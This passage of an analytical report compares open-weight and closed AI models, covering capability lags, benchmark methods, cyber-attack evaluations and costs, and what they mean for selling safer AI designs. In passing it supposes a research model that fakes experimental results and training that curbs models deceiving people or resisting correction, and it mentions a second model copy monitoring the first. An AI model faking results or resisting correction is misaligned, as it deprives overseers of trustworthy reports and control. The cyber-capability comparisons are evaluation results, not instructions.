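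The safe design does not need to match 159 for the first two jobs. But for the job that needs 148, its 2-point lead over the open-weight model gives it no advantage, and it may lose on cost. At Menlo's average prices, a safe design that cost as much as a typical closed model would be more than five times as expensive as an open one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found this pattern on a science benchmark, where open models gave the best results at low and middling cost and closed models made the fewest errors overall. When a job only needs a model that is good enough, the safe design therefore has to meet a demanding standard on cost instead of performance.

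Open models can also affect customers who never use them. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argued that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share. If a closed developer has to cut its prices to keep customers, it has less money for safeguards that make each answer more expensive.

The reply is weaker for long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step job without a mistake about 60% of the time, if mistakes are independent and the model never corrects them. At 98% per step, that falls to about 36%. A difference that hardly matters for a single question can decide whether an agent is useful. Agents already account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, according to Menlo, so a growing share of work may be the kind for which buyers keep wanting better models.

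### A hospital chooses a records assistant

A hospital that wants an AI system to draft discharge letters from patients' records must rule out products it cannot legally or safely use before it compares the letters they produce. Taboga noted that healthcare providers need documented data handling, records they can audit, and a supplier they can hold liable. Model weights downloaded from the internet come with none of these. However, the hospital could run an open-weight model on its own servers, and Nagle told Eastwood in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the data would then never leave those servers. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, reported that open-weight models were more popular in highly regulated industries than in business generally. A local firm that installed and supported the model could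 provide the contract that the downloaded weights lack.

Suppose three products at the same price pass this stage, and the hospital writes 500 letters a day. The hospital will accept any product if at least 95% of its letters need no correction. The hypothetical safe design links every statement to the passage in the record that supports it, and omits anything it cannot trace. It sometimes leaves out something true, so doctors correct more of its letters than the closed model's.

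| Product | Letters needing no correction | Corrections per day |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | 98% | 10 |
| Safe design | 96% | 20 |
| Supported open-weight model | 95% | 25 |

All three are good enough by the hospital's rule, but the hospital still has a reason to prefer the closed model. If each correction takes six minutes, the safe design takes up an extra hour of doctors' time every day. But if the links save a doctor 10 seconds when checking each letter, they save about 83 minutes a day, and the safe design is the better purchase despite its lower score. Without that saving, the safe design would have to be cheaper by the value of the lost hour.

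The hospital can judge this kind of safety for itself, because wrong letters harm its own patients and waste its doctors' time. It has much less reason to give up time for a training method that makes a model less likely to deceive people or resist correction in unusual situations. The hospital may never see one, and most of the benefit would go to other people. If that method took the same hour a day, the hospital would probably buy the closed model, as the second premise predicts.

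### Rivals that are not on sale

Developers that use AI to speed up their own research also compete with each other's unreleased models, because a better research model helps a developer build its next model sooner. Their most important competition may be a model that another company uses privately.

An unreleased model can be well ahead of anything on the market. Cloutier and colleagues noted that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. For Anthropic's Mythos, they assumed that training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Fable. A developer that compared its research model only with released products could therefore be comparing it with models that rivals finished training four to seven months earlier. The end of training is only a rough guide to when a developer's staff can use a model, since they may start before then or have to wait until it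 passes internal tests.

Suppose a laboratory is deciding how to train its next research model. With a model trained the ordinary way, its staff would do two months' work in a month. A safer method would produce a model that is easier to inspect, but staff would do only 1.6 months' work with it. With the best open-weight model, they would do 1.5. The laboratory is three months' work ahead of its nearest rival, which it believes has a model that speeds up research as much as the ordinary method's would.

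The safer method passes easily if the laboratory compares it with the open-weight model. But the laboratory would lose 0.4 months of its lead over its actual rival every month, and the rival would catch up after seven and a half months. The laboratory could slow the loss by using the safer model for only half of its research, perhaps the half that shapes later models, and the ordinary model for the rest. The lead would then last 15 months, but the laboratory would have to train both models and accept the ordinary model's risks in half its work.

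The calculation depends heavily on the rival's speed, which the laboratory cannot check. If the rival has secretly chosen the safer method too, both are working at the same speed and the lead is not shrinking. Two careful laboratories could each use the less safe method because they assume the other is using it. To avoid this, each would need a reliable way to learn how the other trains and uses its internal models, which published benchmark results for released models would not provide.

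The ordinary method may also be slower than it looks. Suppose its model sometimes fakes experimental results, and either laboratory using it would lose so much time finding and redoing the bad work that it would do only 1.7 months' work in a month. The laboratory using the safer method then does only 0.1 months' less work each month than it would with the ordinary method, and its lead lasts 30 months. A safe design that produces more trustworthy research can be competitive even when it seems slower in the short run. The laboratory would have to measure this on its own projects, over long enough for the mistakes to be found.

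## How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones overall

The choice between open-weight and closed models as the baseline matters more the further apart they are. Researchers measure the distance either as a score gap, which is the difference in score between the best closed and best open-weight models on the same date, or as a lag, which is the time an open-weight model takes to match a capability level that a closed model has reached. Estimates of the overall lag published in 2026 range from about two to ten months. Some of that variation is real, because the lag changes with every major release, but much of it comes from which benchmarks researchers choose and how they convert scores into months.

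### Working out one lag by hand

The simplest way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model, find the first closed model that scored higher, and count the days between their releases. The ECI scores Epoch AI published in May 2026 are enough to do this. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On 20 April 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.60, more than any earlier open-weight model. Each closed model in the table set a new record when it came out.

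| Closed model | Release date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.19 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.63 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to score more than 151.60. Google released it 153 days before Kimi K2.6 came out, so the lag was about five months. On the day Kimi K2.6 came out, the best closed model was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 6.1 points higher.

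Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the score gap jumped to 7.8 points. The scores of 159 and 151 in the thought experiment are close to the real ones then. The lag grew only from 153 days to 156, because it was still measured from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to beat Kimi K2.6. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and by 28 May it had reached 191 days.

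A small difference in score can change the lag a lot or not at all. An open-weight model that scored 150.3 on 20 April would have had the same 153-day lag as one that scored 153.4, because both scores fall between those of GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. A model that scored 150.1 would also have been behind GPT-5 Pro, and its lag would have been 195 days. That is six weeks longer for a difference of 0.2 points, which is far less than the uncertainty in an ECI score.

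### How Epoch averages the lag

Epoch's own estimate allows for that uncertainty, and averages over all 148 days from 1 January to 28 May 2026 so that the result does not depend on one release. The calculation has five steps:

1. For each day, Epoch takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far.
2. It lists the models that had held the overall record up to then, and when each of them led.
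3. It draws a random sample from all its benchmark results, with replacement, so some results appear several times and others not at all. It recalculates every model's ECI score from that sample, then repeats the process with new samples. Statisticians call these bootstrap samples.
4. It compares the open-weight model with each past record holder, one sample at a time. If the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up.
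5. It finds the most recent date on which the leading model was one that the open-weight model had plausibly caught up with. The lag for that day is the time since then.

The fourth step compares scores from the same sample because a sample that raises one model's score will often raise another's too. Kimi K2.6's uncertainty interval runs from about 3 points below its score to about 8 above, and Gemini 3 Pro's has almost the same shape. The intervals overlap a great deal, but comparing the two models within each sample removes most of the error they share and leaves the difference between them.

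Suppose Epoch drew 1,000 samples and Kimi K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro in 60 of them. Kimi K2.6 would count as having caught up, even though Gemini 3 Pro did better in the other 940. Gemini 3 Pro held the record until 11 December 2025, so the lag on 20 April would be 130 days instead of 153.

With the 5% rule, Epoch found an average lag of four months. The average rises to six months if an open-weight model must have the higher ECI score to count as having caught up. Four months is therefore a cautious estimate of how far ahead the closed models were, and six months is closer to a best guess. The four-month figure also depends on how much data Epoch has, because noisier scores make it harder to show that a closed model is better, which shortens the measured lag even if the models are no closer. Six months is the more useful number for a developer that wants to know how strong its open-weight competition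 probably is.

### Why 8 points can sound like more than four months

Over the same period, the average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch compared this gap to the one between GPT-5 (150.00) and GPT-5.5 (158.22), which OpenAI released 259 days apart. A reader could therefore conclude from the same analysis either that open-weight models are four months behind or that they trail by an amount that took OpenAI more than eight months to gain.

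The 5% rule explains much of the difference, because it shortens the lag but has no effect on the average score gap. Another reason is that closed models improve in jumps. Kimi K2.6's lag starts on the day Gemini 3 Pro came out, and the best closed model before then had scored only 150.21. If the closed frontier had risen smoothly, it would have passed 151.60 sometime in the previous six weeks, and the lag would have been longer.

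Dividing the score gap by the speed of progress avoids both effects. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came out in September 2024. At that rate,

8 points ÷ 14 points per year × 12 ≈ 7 months.

The same score gap means a shorter lag in periods when models improve faster. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gap would be a lag of 16 months.

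Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows the same relationship in terms of task length, using data from METR. METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for the closed frontier, and that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the best closed model succeeds at 12-hour tasks half the time, the best open-weight model succeeds half the time at tasks of about 7 hours.

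The two measures suit different decisions. For a customer choosing a model today, the score gap measures how much performance they give up by picking the open-weight one, and the lag makes no difference. The lag matters more to a developer thinking of delaying a release, because it shows roughly how long the developer has before people can download something as good.

### Comparing 2026 with earlier years

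In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about a year behind closed ones. In October 2025, it reported an average lag of about three months for the period since January 2023, and an average score gap of 7 points.

The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind. The earlier figure was 3.5 months before rounding, and four months is well inside its 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch also changed its method. In October it measured how long after the closed frontier the open-weight frontier reached each ECI score, then averaged those lags across scores. In May it averaged over days instead.

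The lag varied widely around its 2023 to 2025 average. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months. It scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, which Epoch counted as level because the difference was not statistically significant. But Epoch rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B as level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. For a few weeks that summer there was no measurable gap, so the two baselines were the same.

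Comparing scores from Epoch tables of different dates can also mislead, because Epoch recalculates all the scores as new results come in. The first version of Kimi K2 scored 134.84 in the October 2025 table and 140.60 in the May 2026 table. That change of nearly 6 points equals most of the average score gap, so both scores in a comparison should come from the same table.

### Timing when models cross a threshold

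*How far behind are open models?* measures the lag on 17 separate benchmarks instead of combining them into one index. For most of the benchmarks, it sets thresholds at scores of 5%, 10%, 15% and so on. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, crossed several thresholds, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The study collected about 110 of these lags.

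If a benchmark hasn't tested every important model, the lag it measures can start or end on the wrong date. So the study rejected a threshold if a missing model would probably have changed the lag significantly. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and the researchers sometimes overruled it when they thought it was too strict.

The lag was 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions are not openly available. The lag on both was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

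Even the public figure is slightly longer than Epoch's four months, partly because of how the study counts. Epoch's ECI scores from the summer of 2026 show the effect. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July, scored 157.33. It overtook three former record holders at once, while three later ones were still ahead.

| Closed model | Release date | ECI score | Days until 27 July 2026 | Had an open-weight model overtaken it? |
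|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | 251 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | 228 | Yes |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 | 172 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 | 144 | No |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 | 95 | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | 48 | No |

Kimi K3 has a lag of 144 days under the method used for Kimi K2.6, which counts from the first closed model to score higher, in this case GPT-5.4 Pro. The threshold method gives 217 days from the same scores, because it averages how long the gaps that Kimi K3 closed had lasted.

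A commenter on the LessWrong study noticed this effect and asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on one benchmark. The reply was that Kimi K2.5 had closed a gap that had existed for about ten months, but was itself less than ten months behind. According to the study, its private result means that the best open-weight models perform like the best closed models from 8 to 10 months earlier. Because of how the study measures the lag, that probably overstates how far behind open-weight models are at release.

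### Looking backward and looking forward

The backward-looking lag is how long ago closed models first matched today's best open-weight model. The forward-looking lag is how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. People deciding whether to make sacrifices for safety usually want the forward-looking lag, because they want to know how long a lead will last, but nobody can measure it until open-weight models have caught up.

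The backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ by months, as they do for Gemini 3 Pro. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the backward-looking lag was 153 days, counted from Gemini 3 Pro's release. But Kimi K2.6 had not matched Gemini 3 Pro's ECI score. No open-weight model did until Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, so the forward-looking lag from the same date was 251 days.

The completed lags in the table above fall from 251 days to 228 and then to 172 only because all three ended on the same day, which left the models released later with less time to be ahead. The decline doesn't show that open-weight models were catching up faster. The lags for GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 were still growing, and leaving them out makes recent lags look short.

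*How far behind are open models?* avoids this problem by assigning each lag to the date the open-weight model came out. The 4.3-month lag between o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 is therefore assigned to January 2025, not September 2024. Because every lag assigned to a given date is complete, the study can compare present and past lags fairly. However, its results are of little use for predicting how long the newest closed models will stay ahead.

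### Public and private benchmarks

The study's most important finding is that the lag is nearly twice as long on private benchmarks. It attributes this to developers of open-weight models doing more to raise their scores on public tests. They may fail to remove the test questions from the training data, or may keep adjusting a model until it does well on a particular test. Either way, the model can match a closed model's score without matching its ability. Epoch also warned that its four-month estimate may be too short because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

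Another weakness of the public results is that developers reported many of the older scores themselves and could choose settings that suited their models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of expert knowledge, every open-weight result used to mark when open models caught up with closed ones came from a public or self-reported source, because the main dataset included almost no Chinese open-weight models.

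Several problems with the private benchmarks push the other way and make the lag look too long:

- **Poor hosting.** To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store any data. A fault in a host's software can lower a model's score slightly without anyone noticing.
- **Leaked questions.** OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. The ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning send their questions to closed developers' own services every time someone tests a closed model. If either leak raised closed models' scores, those models would have crossed the thresholds too early.
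- **Luck.** The first model to cross a threshold has often had a slightly lucky result. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models have more chances to be lucky.

The public and private benchmarks also test different things. All three benchmarks that the study classes as reasoning tests are private, so if open models were weaker at reasoning, it would look the same as an effect of secrecy. Six of the 17 benchmarks avoid most problems with self-reported scores, because a single organisation ran every model in the same way. Three of these are public (GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME) and three are private (WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons). Comparing only those six would be cleaner but would leave far fewer data points. It would also not remove the hosting problem, which the researchers could not rule out for WeirdML, a test they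 run themselves.

The private result is probably the better guide for someone buying a model, even if 8 to 10 months is too long, because most of a customer's work involves problems the model has not seen before. The study speculates that the lag on real work is longer still, because large closed developers have more business customers to learn from and may care less about benchmark scores. Those scores can be a poor measure of usefulness. DeepSeek-R1 came out when the measured lag was smallest, yet Cloutier and colleagues wrote that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They thought much better of the open-weight models of summer 2026, and described GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

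All of these estimates understate how far open-weight models trail the best models closed developers have, because Epoch can only score models with enough public results and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. The previous section described a gap of 114 days between the assumed end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable. If a closed developer releases a model 114 days after finishing its training, and an open-weight model matches it 60 days later, the open-weight model arrives 174 days after the closed model's training ended. The gap between the laboratories themselves is smaller than that, because open-weight developers also have their new models before the public does.

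### Figures from after May 2026

Several people measured the lag again between June and December 2026, mostly with indexes from Artificial Analysis. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. The newest estimate, from 3 December, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

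These lags are shorter than most of the earlier ones, but they use different indexes, so they do not show that the lag has shrunk since May. The table compares the lags of four open-weight models. The ECI column uses Epoch's scores from summer 2026 and counts back to the first closed model with a higher score. The other column uses the same kind of calculation on an Artificial Analysis index.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag on the ECI | Lag on an Artificial Analysis index |
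|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 months | 9.8 months (yaroslavvb) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1.1 months | 4.3 months (Raschka) |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6.9 months | 3.4 months (yaroslavvb) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.7 months | 3.1 months (Raschka) |

The two models from 2026 were further behind than the two older ones on the ECI, but closer on the Artificial Analysis indexes. Someone could therefore use the same four models to argue either that open-weight developers are falling behind or that they are catching up.

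The older figures in the right-hand column may be less reliable. Yaroslavvb applied the June 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to models of every age, and its tests are hard enough for today's models. The earliest models all score close to the bottom, where small differences can change their order. Raschka used the same firm's Progress Index instead, because the tests in the Intelligence Index change from one version to the next. The Progress Index should make comparisons over time more reliable. On that index, the lag at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, although Llama 3.1-405B had been only 71 days behind in July 2024.

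A trend based on only a few points is unreliable. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) drew a straight line through past lags on the Intelligence Index and extended it to predict when the lag would reach zero. On the predicted day, Raschka found a lag of 93 days.

The gap on the ECI appears to have narrowed. Mozilla reported a gap of 5 points on 1 September, compared with the average of 8 earlier in the year. At 14 points a year, 5 points would be equal to a little over four months. These overall figures don't apply equally to every skill. For instance, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in hacking.

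The lag also depends on which open-weight models a customer is willing to use. Chinese developers make most of the leading ones, and *How far behind are open models?* got nearly the same results from July 2024 onwards when it counted only Chinese open-weight models. An American government contractor might rule those out. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model on 3 December was Amazon's Ergo, which had come out two days earlier and was 177 days behind the closed frontier. That contractor's open-weight baseline was therefore about twice as far behind as that of a customer who could use Kimi K3.1 Pro.

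## How the lag differs by task, cost and hardware

An overall lag is an average over many kinds of work, and a safe design usually has to compete in only a few of them. The measured lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, varied with the tests used. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted that on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model looked about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own benchmarks, which covered five fields, it was eight months behind. UK AISI found it five months behind on short cybersecurity tasks and further behind on a long one.

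### Short and long cybersecurity tasks

UK AISI's July 2026 study of hacking skills used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. The tasks had four levels of difficulty: 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

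The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model had to complete 32 steps in order, which UK AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. On average it completed as many steps as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

Both lags were shorter than most of the 6-to-10-month lags UK AISI found in 2025. UK AISI gave less weight to the network result because it had only a few simulated networks. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its setup for them.

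In mid-2026, a company selling a safe assistant to security staff for short, separate jobs would have needed it to be within about four months of the best closed models to match GLM-5.2. An assistant that tested whole networks could be almost seven months behind and still get as far as GLM-5.2.

Kimi K3, which came out in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the best closed models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the same network on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed all 32 steps in one run out of ten, compared with six or seven for the most capable closed models. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of exploit, which the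 best closed models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The joint assessment was preliminary, and its network had no defenders. The testers also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, which may block some legitimate security work. For these customers, the best closed model's lead may be smaller than the test measured.

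*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives a newer estimate, made in October with Epoch's Cyber ECI, a cybersecurity counterpart of the ECI. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* describes another estimate, from a study that rated tasks by how long they take human professionals. The table lists both alongside the government figures, including one from a July CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2.

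| Open-weight model | Test | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | UK AISI's internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
| GLM-5 | Tasks rated by human working time (4o4 AI) | 5.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI's short tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI's simulated network | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI's short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI's simulated network | Nearly 7 months |
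| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch's Cyber ECI (Lee and Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

GLM-5.3 is newer and stronger than GLM-5.2, but its measured lag is longer than two of the three measured for GLM-5.2. This is likely in part because the tests differ, and in part because closed models improved suddenly in April 2026. UK AISI counted the gains that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that month among the largest it had seen. If an open-weight model has passed the closed models of February but not those of April, the lag grows every month until a newer open-weight model matches the April models.

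Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for the company, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". They were asking whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, which is an easier standard to meet than an equal score.

There may have been no lag on one narrower skill, finding known security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests this skill, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It was behind both on ExploitBench. These were Z.ai's own results, but if they are right, a safe design sold only for finding known flaws had to meet the same standard in August whether its developer chose an open or closed baseline. GLM-5.3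 did less well on longer tasks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading closed models.

### Why a highly ranked model can fall behind on long tasks

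Kimi K3 was only about three months behind the closed frontier on a general index when its weights came out, so its result on the simulated network may seem surprising. Part of the explanation is that small differences in reliability add up over a long task, as they did in the 50-step job earlier. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of getting through each of the 32 steps, and stops at the first one it fails. The average number of steps it completes is

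*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … + *p*³².

The average is 17 steps if *p* is 95.8% and 28.5 steps if *p* is 99.3%. On a test of single steps, the two models would be only 3.5 percentage points apart, and a general ranking might place them close together.

TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The simple calculation, which treats all steps as equally hard, predicts that a model averaging 17 steps would finish the network in about a quarter of its runs. Kimi K3 finished in one of its ten runs. Ten runs are too few to be sure of the difference, but a lower completion rate would be expected if the last steps are the hardest.

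A model may stall because it lacks the knowledge a step requires or because it loses track of its plan. UK AISI could not tell from the runs which had happened. A safe design that stops for a person's approval after each stage might suffer less from poor planning than an ordinary agent, because the person could redirect it. The pauses would help less if the model lacked expert knowledge that the person didn't have either.

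A model's training may also make its abilities uneven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible cause of Kimi K3's unevenness.

The same pattern appeared before Kimi K3. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On Cybench, which tests agents on security problems, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* gave METR's figures for the November 2025 version of Kimi K2. It succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from February 2025, and 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 15 minutes.

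Open models may lag as much on unfamiliar tasks as on long ones. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis, found that on its coding tasks, open models had still not caught up with OpenAI's o1 after 11 months. General indexes had put DeepSeek-R1 only a few months behind.

Open-weight models sometimes do well on long tasks. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2 beat every other model, open or closed, on PostTrainBench, a test of long-running programming work. The developer of a safe design for long tasks therefore can't assume that it has seven months to spare. It would have to test the best open-weight models on the tasks it wants to sell its system for.

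### Mathematics, science and programming

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the widest comparison of GLM-5.2 with closed models. It found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier. The table compares GLM-5.2's scores with the best result among three newer closed models: Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | Best closed model | Difference in points |
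|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6% | 100% | 1.4 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 95.5% | 97.7% | 2.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% | 4.1 |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5% | 83.0% | 8.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real programs | 75.3% | 89.6% | 14.3 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Security puzzles | 39.3% | 70.5% | 31.2 |
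| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% | 38.4 |

The near-equal scores in mathematics don't show that GLM-5.2 had caught up there. The tests are too easy for today's models, so they have little room to show a difference. The method CAISI uses to combine its benchmarks makes this easier to see. It comes from the scoring of school exams, and gives each AI model a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*. The model's chance of solving the task is then

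*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI scores models' capabilities on a scale where a 400-point lead means about ten times the odds of solving any given task. In its May assessment, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 14 times the odds. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time, a difference of 43 percentage points. If DeepSeek solves an easier task 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.8% of the time, so the same gap in ability makes a difference of less than three points.

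For a customer who only has easy problems, only the three points matter. A safe design that helps pupils with school mathematics gains almost nothing from being more capable than GLM-5.2, so it has to compete on price, how well it explains things, or safety that schools will pay for. By contrast, a safe design that converts old programs into a new language could have scored 38 points below the best closed model on PortBench in July and still matched GLM-5.2.

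CAISI's formula assumes that the same tasks are hard for every AI model. If an open-weight model is unusually good at science questions and unusually bad at converting programs, a single capability score will understate its ability at science questions and overstate its ability to convert programs. CAISI's overall estimate of a six-month lag for GLM-5.2 may therefore be wrong for almost any particular product.

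Some of the difference between the two programming tests is probably due to PortBench being private. CAISI wrote it and has not released it, while SWE-Bench Verified is public. *How far behind are open models?* also found a longer lag on private tests. The prompt can also affect scores. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

### Assembling furniture

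Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a benchmark that combines pictures with practical reasoning, where the best score rose from 28% to 80% in the ten months to September 2026. The benchmark uses 60 photographs from three furniture builds. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes the test that inspired it, in which staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the instruction manual and asked which step first used each part.

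That seven-month lag is three months longer than the overall average Edwards and Emberson (2026) calculated for the first part of the year in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. It also meant a large gap in scores, which were rising quickly. If scores rose steadily, they gained about 36 points in seven months, so the best open-weight model would have scored around 44% when the best closed one scored 80%. A safe assistant that guided people through repairs or assembly could have given up a great deal of accuracy and still been better than anything they could download. But its advantage would shrink as scores approached 100%, even if the lag stayed at seven months.

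### Price

Many customers would accept the ability of an older model if it were cheap enough. UK AISI compared each open-weight model with the closed model that performed most similarly on the short tasks. The short-task prices below cover only tasks that both models solved every time.

| Open-weight model | Closed model | Cost of a full network run | Cost of a short task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | $46 against about $85 | $6.12 against $15.17 |
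| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | $1.19 against about $85 | $0.28 against $12.50 |

These are estimates from the developers' advertised prices. UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so the actual cost may have differed.

The price of repeated input probably explains much of the difference in cost between the two open-weight models. An agent rereads the record of its work each time it acts, and developers charge less for text the model has already read. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives Z.ai's prices per million tokens as $1.40 for new input, $0.26 for repeated input and $4.40 for output. A run of 100 million tokens for $46 averages $0.46 per million, so at these prices at least four-fifths of the tokens must have been repeated input. DeepSeek charged $0.0145 per million for repeated input in the spring, about an eighteenth of Z.ai's price.

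Suppose a company builds a safe design from GLM-5.2 and has a second copy read everything the first one does, which doubles the cost. A network run then costs $92, and Opus 4.5 gets just as far for less. If the company uses DeepSeek V4-Pro instead, the run costs $2.38. The company could then afford far more checking, but it would start from a weaker model.

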